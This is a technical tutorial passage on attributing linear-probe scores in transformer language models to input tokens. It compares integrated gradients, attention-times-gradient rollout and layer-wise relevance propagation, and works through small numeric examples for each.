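At the point (1, 1) the sum is above the cap, so both gradients are 0. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) uses a small network with this flat region to show that important inputs can have zero gradient. A toxicity score might behave similarly for a sentence with two insults if either alone is enough to produce the full score.

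Softmax creates flat regions inside attention. In the earlier example, a late head at the full stop gives weight 0.5 to the comma, 0.2 to "idiot" and 0.3 to everything else, which would contribute 4, 5 and 0 at full weight. The head therefore contributes their weighted average, 3, and raising the comma's attention score (the number that enters the softmax) increases s at a rate of 0.5 × (4 − 3) = 0.5. If the comma's score were much higher, so that the weights were 0.995, 0.002 and 0.003, the average would be 3.99 and the rate would fall to about 0.01. Yet returning the comma's score to its previous value would still reduce the head's contribution from 3.99 to 3. If "idiot" had raised that score by changing the comma's key, the gradient would attribute almost none of this effect to "idiot".

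Layer normalization causes a different error, the same one that affects a cosine target. Doubling a vector before normalization leaves the result unchanged, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, so gradient×input is zero. Llama models normalize each embedding before the first attention block. Gradient×input therefore gives "idiot" no credit for what a first-layer head copies from it, even if replacing the word with "genius" would change the copied content completely. The word can still receive credit through the residual stream, which carries the unnormalized embedding to later layers.

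Gradients are also noisy in deep models. Each layer multiplies the gradient by another matrix that depends on the current activations, so a small change to the input can alter the product a great deal. Activation functions with a sharp corner, such as the one in the example above, make the gradient jump. SmoothGrad reduces the noise by averaging over n slightly altered copies of the input:

(1/n) Σᵢ ∇ⱼs(x + εᵢ)

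where each εᵢ is random Gaussian noise. This costs n backward passes and smooths out small irregularities, but it doesn't help if the whole neighbourhood is flat.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients avoids the flat region by collecting gradients along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the real input x. Token j gets

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∇ⱼs(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

At α = 0 the model receives the baseline, and at α = 1 it receives the real text. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the scores add up to the difference between the two outputs, a property they call completeness. To see why, let φ(α) = s(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the probe score along the line. By the chain rule,

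φ′(α) = Σⱼ (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∇ⱼs(x′ + α(x − x′))

Integrating the right side from 0 to 1 gives Σⱼ IGⱼ, and integrating the left side gives φ(1) − φ(0). Hence

Σⱼ IGⱼ = s(x) − s(x′)

Isolated corners don't affect the proof, as long as s is continuous. The paper assumes an output between 0 and 1, but the proof doesn't use that range, so it also holds for a probe score.

With the baseline (0, 0), the path for the capped sum runs through the points (α, α), where f = min(2α, 1). Both gradients are 1 until α = 0.5 and 0 afterwards, so each input gets 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The total is 1, which equals f(1, 1) − f(0, 0). Leave-one-out gives both inputs 0, because f(0, 1) and f(1, 0) are also 1. The zeros are correct for a reviewer who wants to know whether deleting one insult would clear the prompt, while the scores of 0.5 divide the whole increase equally between the two insults.

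Completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions. If the path raised x₁ to 1 before changing x₂, x₁ would get the full 1 and x₂ nothing, and the sum would still be right. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal shares to interchangeable inputs with equal values. Averaging over every order of adding the inputs also does this, but can give different results. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), integrated gradients assigns everything to x₁, whereas averaging gives each input one half. They concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that the uniqueness proofs all restrict the allowed methods and paths in advance. Satisfying the axioms, which also require the same result for any two networks that compute the same function, is therefore weak evidence that a particular heatmap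 is right.

Other methods divide the increase differently. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) treats each small step along the path as a change in output that a method must divide among the inputs. Integrated gradients divides this change roughly in proportion to the gradients, while IDGI uses their squares, which gives less to inputs with small, noisy gradients.

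For a probe, the computation goes as follows:

1. Choose a baseline with the same number of tokens as the text. Run the model on both, up to the probe's layer, and record s(x) and s(x′).
2. For k = 1, …, m, set the embeddings to x′ + (k/m)(x − x′), run the model to the same layer, and backpropagate from w.
3. Average the m gradients for each token, and take the dot product with xⱼ − x′ⱼ.
4. Add up the token scores and compare the total with s(x) − s(x′). If the gap is too large, increase m.

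Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the difference, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. The capped sum shows why the check is needed. With m = 20, only the nine points before α = 0.5 have a gradient of 1 (if the gradient at the corner counts as 0), so each input gets 0.45 and the total is 10% too low. With m = 300, the error is under 1%. Placing each point at the middle of its interval, at (k − ½)/m, gives the exact answer here with 20 steps and often improves accuracy in other cases.

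The 5% rule can mislead with a probe when the text and the baseline have nearly equal scores, because even a tiny absolute error is then a huge percentage of the difference. It is better to compare the absolute error with the usual spread of probe scores. Passing the check shows that the sum approximates the integral well, but not that the baseline was a sensible choice.

Integrated gradients can handle a saturated softmax, where the gradient is close to zero. Suppose a head attends to two tokens whose attention scores differ by 10. The higher-scoring token has a weight of 0.99995, and the slope of that weight with respect to the difference is 0.000045, so gradient×input assigns only 0.00045 to the difference. Integrating from a difference of 0, where the weights are equal, assigns it 0.49995, the full change in weight. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026)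 uses this approach, with 64 steps, to explain single attention weights.

The method also works with middle-layer states as sources, but the details matter. One can interpolate the states directly, between their values on the baseline and on the real text. One can also interpolate the embeddings and track how each state y changes along the way, which gives a score called conductance:

∫₀¹ ∇_y s · (dy/dα) dα

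*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) criticizes a common shortcut that averages the gradient over the embedding path and multiplies it by the total change in y. The shortcut ignores that y may change faster on some parts of the path than on others. For example, if y = α² and s = y², the score s rises from 0 to 1 along the path. Both of the other methods assign y the full 1, but the shortcut assigns it only 2/3.

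### Choosing a baseline for a probe

A baseline represents the absence of what one wants to explain. Bau Lab's *Week 7* course notes on attribution list zero vectors, padding tokens, mask tokens, average embeddings and unrelated text as options, and warn that the choice can change the scores dramatically.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and gives an output near zero, so that the token scores add up to the output. For text they suggest all-zero embeddings, because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. But zero has no special meaning for a raw probe score.

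An all-zero input may have a large probe score. GPT-2 adds learned position vectors and bias terms, which produce a nonzero hidden state even if every token embedding is zero. Suppose this state scores 15 and the sentence about the brother scores 12. Integrated gradients would then distribute −3 among the tokens, and the heatmap would make a toxic sentence look less toxic than an empty one. Llama models have no such position vectors or biases. If every embedding is zero, including the start-of-text marker's, all hidden states are zero and s is exactly 0. The method then distributes all 12 points, including the 10 that an average text would get.

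Normalization makes integrated gradients hard to compute accurately from a zero baseline. As α grows from 0, a normalized embedding quickly gets close to its final value and then barely changes. If the embedding's entries have a root mean square of 1 and the constant in the divisor is 10⁻⁶, the normalized vector reaches 99.5% of its final length by α = 0.01. A sum over 20 evenly spaced points starts at α = 0.05, so it misses nearly all of this change. The check on the total should reveal the error, but fixing it takes many more points near zero.

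Liu and colleagues found a related problem when they explained logits in this way. At α near 0.01, the gradients were large and fell almost entirely on the first few tokens. They attribute this to attention sinks, where many heads attend to the start of the text regardless of its content. At intermediate α, the highest gradients were often on function words such as "and". In one example, the gradient norm showed that "Columbia" strongly influenced the logit for "liberal", but integrated gradients obscured this by giving early tokens large scores. A probe reads a state that passes through the same attention heads, so it should face the same risk. However, *GrAInS* (2025) found integrated gradients the most reliable of the gradient methods it tested on output targets.

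Padding tokens are real entries in the vocabulary, but *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that models trained to predict the next token never learn to treat padding, or a zero vector, as missing information. The paper's model learns to fill in masked tokens, so its mask embedding does represent missing information. Most chat models have no such embedding. Some also lack a separate padding token and use the end-of-text marker instead, which Liu and colleagues warn can act as an attention sink.

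A padding baseline works better if it keeps the surrounding format. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) replaces only the user's words and keeps the chat template and special tokens. The template tokens then get zero attribution, because xⱼ − x′ⱼ is zero for them. For a probe on a chat model, this removes the part of the score that comes from the template alone.

The mean embedding represents a typical token and avoids the steep region near zero if its norm isn't too small. However, a sequence that repeats this embedding at every position isn't a typical text, and its probe score can differ from the average score of real texts because the network is nonlinear. For example, the function x² is 0 at the average of −1 and 1, but the average of its values at those two points is 1.

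A matched prompt without the concept is the easiest baseline to interpret because it is a real sentence that a reader can compare with the original. Completeness means that the attributions sum to the difference between the two prompts' scores. If the "angel" baseline also replaces "never" with "always", that difference is split between the two changed words. Polite rewrites often differ in length from the originals, so one may have to align the tokens first.

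A matched prompt always gives unchanged words an attribution of exactly zero. If the probe responds to "brother" for some irrelevant reason, this won't show up with a baseline that also contains "brother". Checking for such a cue requires a baseline that changes the cue as well, or a neutral one such as padding.

In each case, it helps to compute s(x′) first and compare it with the scores of ordinary harmless texts. If s(x′) is far outside their range, the attributions to the prompt's words will reflect the baseline's unusual score. A normal score doesn't guarantee a suitable baseline, though. Sundararajan and colleagues note that a tiny, carefully designed perturbation can make a picture of a microscope score zero for "elephant". Attributions from such a baseline may mostly reflect the perturbation.

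### Paths through real words

Even when both endpoints are real sentences, the line between them passes through inputs that don't correspond to any text. For example, the midpoint between the embeddings of "angel" and "idiot" is not the embedding of any word. The model was never trained on such vectors, so its gradients there may have little to do with how it processes text.

This matters less when the baseline changes only one token. By completeness, that token's attribution is s(x) − s(x′) on any path, so the model's behaviour at the intermediate points affects only the accuracy of the numerical sum. When several tokens change, the path also determines each token's share of the difference.

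Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, replace the straight line with a series of points near real words. From the current word, their algorithm picks an anchor among its nearest neighbours in the embedding space. It then adjusts any coordinate of the anchor that doesn't lie between the word and the baseline, so that every coordinate moves steadily in one direction. The adjusted vector becomes the next point on the path, and the search continues from the anchor. Each token's score is the sum of gradients multiplied by the steps between points:

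Σₖ ∇ⱼs(xᵏ) · (xⱼᵏ⁺¹ − xⱼᵏ)

Completeness still holds for the exact integral, because the proof works for any smooth path between the endpoints.

They tested the method on three BERT-type models, each fine-tuned to classify sentiment on three datasets, so the target was a class prediction rather than a probe direction inside a generative model. The new paths came closer to real words and gave better results than straight ones in eight of nine settings. But in a typical case the average distance to the nearest word fell by only about a third, from 0.344 to 0.227, and this distance was only weakly correlated with attribution quality. For one model, choosing anchors at random from the whole vocabulary also beat the straight path on all three datasets. On IMDB film reviews, random anchors gave most of the full search's improvement. So staying near some real words seems to help, even if they aren't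 similar to the original.

Adding steps to a straight-line path reduces the error in the total attribution, but Sanyal and Ren found that the error grew with the word-based search, where more steps mean more anchors and a longer path. To reduce the error, they kept the path and inserted midpoints between its existing points. Three rounds of insertion lowered the average error from 4.9% to 1.9%, but the attributions did slightly worse on a faithfulness test that removed the top-ranked words.

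Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, propose another nonlinear path that stays close to real words. They report that their method outperforms existing ones on nearly all the measures they used for sentiment classification and question answering.

*Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) instead moves one word at a time from the baseline to its true embedding, while all other words keep their true values. The model therefore always sees a real sentence with at most one unnatural vector in it. But by the completeness proof for a single token, the word's total before any rescaling is exactly

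s(x) − s(x with x′ⱼ in place of xⱼ)

This is the leave-one-out effect of replacing the word with its baseline. Computing it takes two forward passes and no gradients. In the capped sum, it is 0 for both inputs.

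## Attention weights multiplied by gradients

Gradient×input and integrated gradients assign a probe score to token vectors. Attention×gradient assigns it to the links between tokens, with one number for each attention weight. If a head at position i gives weight Aᵢⱼ to source token j, the link's score is

Eᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ × ∂s/∂Aᵢⱼ

The simplest case is a head that writes straight to the probe, so that i is the reading position and only the residual stream lies between the two. The head adds W_O Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ to the hidden state, and therefore Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (w·W_O vⱼ) to s. Differentiating with respect to one weight, with the others fixed, gives

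∂s/∂Aᵢⱼ = w·W_O vⱼ,  so  Eᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ (w·W_O vⱼ)

W_O vⱼ is the value vector after the output projection. The result is exact, and it matches the share Popovič and Färber's TokenScore gives to position j for a single head and direction. For any other head, the gradient g at the head's output replaces w, and the score is a first-order estimate. The derivative also treats the weights as independent, although softmax forces them to sum to one.

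### What the gradient adds to raw attention

For the late head in the earlier example, raw attention is 0.5 for the comma, 0.2 for "idiot" and 0.3 for everything else, whether the probe measures toxicity or truthfulness. Multiplying these weights by w·W_O vⱼ, which is 4, 5 and 0 respectively, gives scores of 2, 1 and 0. These scores depend on the concept, and tokens that receive attention but contribute nothing along w get zero. A token whose W_O vⱼ points against w gets a negative score.

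*Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) compares attention alone with attention multiplied by positive gradients. The comparison used BERT models that classify the sentiment or topic of a text, so the target was a class output. The gradient version identified influential words better on all the datasets.

Some newer methods change one part of the formula. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, score a token by its attention weight, the length of its value vector and that vector's alignment with the layer's output. The score is signed without needing a target, but it is the same for every concept. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) explains a next-token logit with value vectors and the gradient at the attention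 output. It replaces the softmax weights with rescaled query-key similarities, because softmax often puts nearly all the weight on a few tokens.

### Combining the layers

A map of one head stops at the comma, even if an earlier head copied the comma's content from "idiot". Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced, follows such routes using attention weights alone. It averages the heads in each layer, mixes the result equally with the identity matrix I, and multiplies the layers:

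Â = 0.5 A + 0.5 I,  rollout = Â_L ⋯ Â₂ Â₁

The identity represents the residual connection, through which each position keeps its own content. Each entry of the product sums all routes from one token to another, with each route weighted by the product of its link weights. Rollout does not take a target, so it gives the same map for every probe at a position. Abnar and Zuidema tested it on models without a causal mask and warned that in causal models it would favour the first tokens, because more positions can attend to them. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) still uses the method, but as an approximation of how the hidden states evolve, not an exact description.

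Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, added gradients to rollout. Their target was a class output. With a probe score instead, the procedure is:

1. Run the model up to the probe's layer, keep the attention weights of every head, and backpropagate from s to get a gradient for each weight.
2. Multiply each weight by its gradient and set negative products to zero.
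3. Average over the heads in each layer to get a matrix Ā.
4. Start with R = I. From the lowest layer upward, replace R with R + Ā R.
5. Read the row of R that belongs to the reading position.

The final matrix is (I + Ā_L) ⋯ (I + Ā₁). An earlier paper by the same group, *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020), multiplied the gradient by the relevance that layer-wise relevance propagation assigns to each attention weight. The 2021 version multiplied the gradient by the attention weight itself and did about as well on image classification, with much less code.

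The gradients of s are zero in the layers above the probe, so those layers' factors reduce to I. Plain rollout doesn't use gradients, so one must leave those layers out by hand.

Chefer and colleagues read the row of a special classification token, which collects information for the final decision. For the sentence about the brother, the correct row is the full stop's, the eleventh, even if the prompt continues after it. The identity matrix adds 1 to the full stop's entry in that row. Image studies usually discard the classification token's entry, but the full stop is part of the text, so subtracting the 1 and keeping the rest is better.

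In *SPARC*, Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025) applied the 2021 procedure to an internal target. They trained a sparse autoencoder whose features have the same meaning across two image models and a text model, then backpropagated from a single feature. While a feature is active, its value is a dot product plus a constant, so the calculation is the same as for a probe whose w is the feature's encoder vector. For a feature that responds to cats, "cat" got the highest relevance in an example caption. The quantitative tests covered only images, where maps from features matched object outlines slightly less well (overlap scores of 0.131 to 0.137) than maps from the similarity between an image and the object's name (0.157).

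### Multiplying scores across layers

Attention weights are proportions, so multiplying them along a route makes some sense. A weight multiplied by its gradient is an amount of the target. Cui and Fan (2026), in *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE*, compare multiplying these amounts together to a mistake in predicting a length. If each link contributes some metres, the product of two links is in square metres and can't meaningfully be added to a length.

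For a probe, this means that the length of w can change the ranking of the tokens. Suppose the late head's links score 2 for the comma and 1 for "idiot", and an early head copied all the comma's toxic content from "idiot". The link from the comma to "idiot" then also scores 2, because the same two points pass through it. With one head per layer and no other links, the procedure gives:

| Length of w | "idiot" | Comma |
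|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 | 2 |
| One tenth | 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 0.2 |

Tracing the score to the embeddings would give "idiot" all 3 points in the first row and all 0.3 in the second. Shortening w doesn't change what the probe detects if the threshold is scaled by the same factor, yet it ranks the comma above the insult. This can happen in practice because probe scores differ so much in scale, as they did between the two models that Palit and colleagues studied.

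Cui and Fan measured head-averaged link scores in an image classifier, using 5,000 images and class outputs as targets. Of 2.3 billion scores, only four reached 1, and the mean was about 0.00002. Products of such small scores from different layers are negligible, and removing image patches in the order given by a plain sum over layers had nearly the same effect as using the full method. In a three-layer toy model, however, multiplying the inputs by 10,000 made the products far larger than the sum.

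When the products are negligible, the row for the reading position contains little more than its direct links. That may be acceptable for a classification token that attends to every patch, but it suits language models less well, because sentiment and factual information often pass through intermediate tokens. For example, "idiot" would lose most of the credit that reached the full stop through the comma.

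Dividing each row by its sum would remove the dependence on the length of w. Chefer and colleagues do something similar for models that combine text and images, because the gradients make the accumulated values small, but they don't do it for models with self-attention alone. Cui and Fan avoid the products by calculating integrated gradients for the input to every attention block and adding up the maps. However, each layer's map already divides roughly the whole target, so a token's total is no longer a share of s and partly reflects how many layers its position held the information for.

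### Evidence against the concept

Setting negative products to zero is a problem for concepts with two sides. Take a sentiment probe that gives positive reviews high scores, applied to the final full stop of "This is not a good film." Suppose a head there gives weight 0.3 to "good", whose value vector adds 5 at full weight, and 0.4 to "not", whose value vector adds −6:

| Word | Link score | After removing negatives |
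|---|---|---|
| "good" | 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 | 1.5 |
| "not" | 0.4 × (−6) = −2.4 | 0 |
| Total | −0.9 | 1.5 |

The map shows only the word that raised the sentiment score, even though the head lowers the score. "This is a good film" could produce the same map. In a real model, an early layer may already have combined "not" with "good", so that the state at "good" carries negative sentiment. The link to "good" in the late layer would then be negative too, and the map would be almost empty.

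*Grad-SAM* (2022) gives a reason for removing negative values. It scored each token by summing a whole row of attention links. In its experiments, many attention weights were close to zero but had negative gradients, and these small negative terms could cancel the few large positive ones. The argument is weaker for a probe map that keeps a separate number for each source token, because the map doesn't sum over a row, though some cancellation between heads remains.

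*BEE* (2024) uses the signed alternative, which skips the removal, for image classifiers and calls it gradient rollout. Cui, Fan and Chen (2026), in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, compared three options on image classifiers, again with class logits as targets. Absolute gradients highlighted the same objects whatever the class. Signed gradients worked well on images containing two animals, giving positive scores to the target animal and negative scores to the other. They did badly on images of a single object, failing to cover all of it.

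In a numerical test, Cui and colleagues attached a picture of a zebra to each of 5,000 images and computed attributions for the original class. Signed and positive gradients gave similar results when the highest-scoring patches were masked first. Signed gradients worked clearly better when the lowest-scoring patches were masked first, because the zebra was masked before the original image and the classifier's accuracy initially rose. "Not a good film" resembles these combined images because it contains evidence both for and against a class.

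Multiplying signed scores across layers causes a new error. Each link's score uses the gradient of s itself, so it already has the sign of the link's effect on s. If one head copies negative sentiment from "not" to "film" and another copies it from "film" to the full stop, both links might score −2. Their product is +4, which counts "not" as evidence of positive sentiment. This hardly matters in an image classifier with tiny scores, but it could with a large probe score.

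To avoid the sign error, one can run the positive-only procedure with w and again with −w, then subtract the second map from the first. Within a single layer, the result equals the signed map. Across layers, the route through "film" now counts as −4, which has the right sign, but its size still depends on the length of w.

### What averaging the heads hides

If one head adds 3 to the score through a token and another subtracts 3 through the same token, the signed average over the two heads is 0 and the positive-only average is 1.5. Neither average shows that the heads have opposite effects, so the large link scores are worth checking before averaging.

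Averaging over heads also joins links into routes that don't exist. Suppose one early head copies toxicity from "idiot" to the comma, while another copies grammatical information from "never" to the comma. If the late head reads only the toxicity from the comma, no toxicity reaches the full stop from "never" by this route. But the grammatical information may raise s in another way, such as by changing what a later token attends to. The link from the comma to "never" then has a positive score, and the procedure multiplies it by the late head's link to the comma. Keeping the heads separate wouldn't fully solve this, because a link score doesn't show which part of a state the next head uses.

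*Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (Song, Cui and colleagues, 2024) restricts the calculation to two kinds of attention heads. Positional heads put their largest weight on the same relative position, such as the previous token, more than 80% of the time. Syntactic heads follow one of four grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its subject, more often than a fixed position would explain. The method combines relevance propagation with the positive-only rollout. It outperformed eight alternatives on text classification and question answering, which suggests the remaining heads add noise to explanations of outputs on those tasks.

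However, this selection is the same for every concept. A toxicity probe may depend on a head that fits neither description, and removing that head would hide part of what raised the score. Selecting heads by how much they write along w would suit a probe better, but would miss early heads that act through other tokens.

### Concept sensitivity weighted by attention

Eggen and colleagues also combine attention with a concept direction, but to explain the model's output. They start from TCAV, a method that measures how a class logit changes when a hidden state moves along a concept direction. Their version gives each token j the score

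Cⱼ = aⱼ × (∂z/∂hⱼ)·w

where z is the class logit, w has length one, and aⱼ is the attention that the classification token gives to j, averaged over heads.

The backward pass starts from the logit, and w is only the direction of a hypothetical change in the token's state. The formula does not use w·hⱼ, the amount of the concept present at the token. In a model that refuses toxic requests, "brother" could get a high value because adding toxicity there would make a refusal more likely, even if the word contributed nothing to the toxicity score. Apart from the attention weight, Cⱼ is the factor k that linked the score map to the output map, calculated separately at each token.

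Eggen and colleagues included the attention weight because, in their image classifier, sensitivity varied a lot between image patches in early layers, where attention was nearly uniform, but became more even in deeper layers, where attention was more selective. However, the gradient already passes through the attention in later layers, so the extra weight partly counts attention twice.

The tests used only images. The method usually ranked the expected concept highest in the deeper layers, but its maps were less consistent. At the same layer, the spotted regions had positive sensitivity to the concept "dotted" in one picture of a dalmatian, but some had negative sensitivity in another.

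## Layer-wise relevance propagation started from a concept direction

Like the attention methods, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) follows routes through intermediate tokens, but it divides amounts instead of multiplying them. Each unit in the network receives a share of the target, called its relevance, and passes it down to the units that fed it. If a late head assigns 2 points of a toxicity score to the comma, an early head that wrote to the comma divides those 2 points among its own sources. Making w ten times shorter makes every token's share ten times smaller but doesn't change the ranking.

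Conservation means that the relevance at each layer adds up to the same total, here s. *Playing the network backward* (2026) notes the usual exception, that biases and the small constants added to prevent division by zero absorb part of the relevance.

### Starting values for a probe

A probe is a linear layer with a single output, so its score already comes as a sum over the coordinates of h. Coordinate j starts with

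Rⱼ = wⱼhⱼ

and these values add up to s. Every other position in that layer starts with zero. Starting inside the network is normal for LRP. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, also explain single neurons this way, although most of their tests explain logits.

Many gradient programs start the backward pass from 1 by default. In LRP, this divides a total relevance of 1 among the coordinates, so coordinate j gets wⱼhⱼ / s. Suppose two coordinates contribute 6.00 and −5.99, which makes s = 0.01. Starting from 1 gives them 600 and −599. If a tiny edit changes the second contribution to −6.01, the values become −600 and 601, because dividing by a negative s reverses every sign. Starting from s gives about 6 and −6 in both cases.

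Large shares can still cancel when propagation starts from s. A score of 12 could be the sum of 300 and −288. The token responsible for the 300 would then get 25 times the score, and a 1% error in its share would be 3 points, a quarter of s. Printing Σ|wⱼhⱼ| next to s is useful because a large ratio between them means that small errors matter.

Subtracting the average state to reduce the cancellation, so that coordinate j starts with wⱼ(hⱼ − μⱼ), can make the propagation unstable, because the rules for lower layers divide relevance by a unit's value. If hⱼ is nearly zero and μⱼ isn't, the next step divides a sizeable relevance by a number near zero. Achtibat and colleagues describe the same failure for other rules that give relevance to a unit whose value is zero. Computing separate token maps for the text and a contrasting prompt, then subtracting one from the other, avoids the problem.

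The score's arbitrary zero is also a problem. The *Quickstart* for LXT, a software library for running LRP on transformers, warns that GPT-2 produces mostly negative logits, which can flip the signs of a heatmap. It suggests a contrastive start, with 1 for the chosen logit and −1/N for each of the others, where N is the number of possible tokens. A probe can have the same problem. If average texts score −50 and a toxic one scores −35, the toxic text's map adds up to −35, although the text scores above average. The equivalent fix is to subtract the average map of several other concepts. Because the LRP map, like gradient×input, is linear in the starting direction, this takes only one pass, started from w minus the average of their directions.

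### Linear layers, activations and normalization

For a linear layer with outputs zⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢWᵢⱼ + bⱼ, LRP uses the epsilon rule:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [aᵢWᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε sign(zⱼ))] Rⱼ

CRP uses this proportional rule, with a tiny constant ε to prevent division by zero. Suppose two inputs add 3 and −1 to an output and the bias adds 2, so that z = 4. If the output's relevance is 4, the inputs get 3 and −1. The remaining 2 stays with the bias and never reaches a token. Achtibat and colleagues count this relevance as preserved because a bias can be treated as an extra input whose value is always one. In a token map of a model with biases, such as GPT-2, it appears as a gap between the map's total relevance and s.

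The same rule applies to additions in the residual stream. If the state below contributes 5 to a coordinate and an attention block contributes −4, a relevance of 1 splits into 5 and −4.

An activation function in an MLP has one input and one output, so there is nothing to divide. The identity rule passes everything through:

R_in = R_out

In effect, this replaces the slope of the function g at z with g(z)/z, the average slope between 0 and z. The difference matters where g is flat. For the capped sum min(x₁ + x₂, 1) at (1, 1), both gradients are 0. LRP passes the output's relevance of 1 through the cap and splits it equally, giving each input 0.5. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline gives the same answer but needs many backward passes.

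Normalization also uses the identity rule, with the divisor treated as a constant. In LayerNorm, the subtraction of the mean is linear and follows the epsilon rule, while the learned offset β absorbs relevance like any other bias. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, had identified LayerNorm and attention heads as the main reasons why gradients give unreliable explanations of transformers. Achtibat and colleagues point out that with an ordinary linear approximation, the constant term would absorb a share of

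Var(h) / (Var(h) + ε)

where ε is now the small constant inside LayerNorm. At typical values this is more than 99%. With the divisor held constant, "idiot" keeps its credit for what a first-layer head copies from it, which gradient×input sets to almost zero. The cost is that a token gets no credit for changing the length of the state, even if that shrinks everyone else's contribution.

### Attention with constant weights, and without

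Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights as constants too, and this variant is now called CP-LRP, for conservative propagation. A head's output Oᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ is then linear in the values, and coordinate p of the value at position j gets

R(vⱼₚ) = Σᵢ (Aᵢⱼvⱼₚ / Oᵢₚ) Rᵢₚ

with ε left out to keep the formula short. For a head that writes straight to the probe, position j gets Aᵢⱼ(w·W_O vⱼ), the same number as attention×gradient. LRP then continues down from vⱼ into the state at position j.

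CP-LRP conserves relevance apart from biases, but it assigns none to the queries and keys. If "never" raises the toxicity score only by making the full stop attend to the comma, CP-LRP assigns "never" no relevance for that effect.

AttnLRP sends relevance through the weights as well. It first divides a head's relevance among the products Aᵢⱼvⱼₚ with the epsilon rule, then splits each product's relevance equally between its two factors:

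R(Aᵢⱼ) = Σₚ (Aᵢⱼvⱼₚ / 2Oᵢₚ) Rᵢₚ

R(vⱼₚ) = Σᵢ (Aᵢⱼvⱼₚ / 2Oᵢₚ) Rᵢₚ

The split is equal because setting either factor to zero removes the whole product. Averaging over both orders of adding the factors also gives each factor half. Without the 2, the epsilon rule would give the full amount to both the weight and the value, which doubles the total.

The weights' relevance then has to pass through softmax. Write xⱼ for the attention scores that enter softmax and aⱼ for the weights that leave it. AttnLRP uses

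R(xⱼ) = xⱼ (R(aⱼ) − aⱼ Σₖ R(aₖ))

This is gradient×input applied to softmax, and it doesn't conserve relevance. Achtibat and colleagues defend that on the grounds that softmax turns N zeros into N weights of 1/N, so part of its output doesn't come from its input and absorbs relevance as a bias would. They also tried forcing conservation, either by spreading the missing relevance evenly over the scores or by using the identity rule. When they explained one Llama 2 logit, these versions produced values of up to about 10¹⁵, compared with values between −4 and 4 for AttnLRP and CP-LRP.

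Each score is the product of a query and a key, so AttnLRP again splits its relevance equally between them. It does the same for the two vectors multiplied in the gated MLPs of Llama models. For comparison, Achtibat and colleagues extended CP-LRP to these layers by treating the activated gate as a constant.

### One small head by hand

We can use the late head at the full stop again, with a single third token standing for everything but the comma and "idiot". The comma, "idiot" and the third token have attention scores of 0.511, −0.405 and 0, which give weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. At full weight they would add 4, 5 and 0, so the head's total is 3, which we assume is all of s.

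CP-LRP gives 0.5 × 4 = 2 to the comma, 0.2 × 5 = 1 to "idiot" and nothing to the third token. AttnLRP gives half of each amount to the values and half to the weights. The weights then hold 1, 0.5 and 0, for a total of 1.5, and the softmax rule gives:

- comma: 0.511 × (1 − 0.5 × 1.5) = 0.128
- "idiot": −0.405 × (0.5 − 0.2 × 1.5) = −0.081
- third token: 0 × (0 − 0.3 × 1.5) = 0

Half of each result goes to that token's key and half to the query at the full stop.

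| | Comma | "idiot" | Third token | Full stop (query) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| AttnLRP, values | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| AttnLRP, keys and query | 0.064 | −0.041 | 0 | 0.023 | 0.047 |
| AttnLRP, sum | 1.064 | 0.459 | 0 | 0.023 | 1.547 |

Softmax absorbed about 1.45 of the 1.5 points that entered the weights, so an AttnLRP map needn't add up to s, even in a model with no biases.

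The halving repeats at each hop of a longer route. Suppose an early head at the comma attended only to "idiot" and copied everything from it. CP-LRP passes the comma's 2 points on, so "idiot" ends up with all 3. AttnLRP passes half of the 1 point at the comma's value to the value at "idiot". The other half goes to the early head's weights and disappears, because the softmax rule returns zero when one weight is 1. "Idiot" gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 point through the values, a third of what CP-LRP gives it. A route with n hops keeps 1/2ⁿ of its relevance in the values. Relevance that stays in the full stop's own residual stream isn't halved, so AttnLRP can understate the relevance of words whose content travelled through other tokens. Whether the keys and queries make up for this depends on the text.

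### A modified gradient pass

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) proves that modifying a few operations, while keeping their outputs the same, lets ordinary gradients implement all the rules above without a special backward algorithm.

For linear layers, no change is needed. Define relevance as value times gradient, so that Rⱼ = zⱼ·∂s/∂zⱼ. By the chain rule, ∂s/∂aᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ ∂s/∂zⱼ, and multiplying by aᵢ gives

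Rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢWᵢⱼ (Rⱼ / zⱼ)

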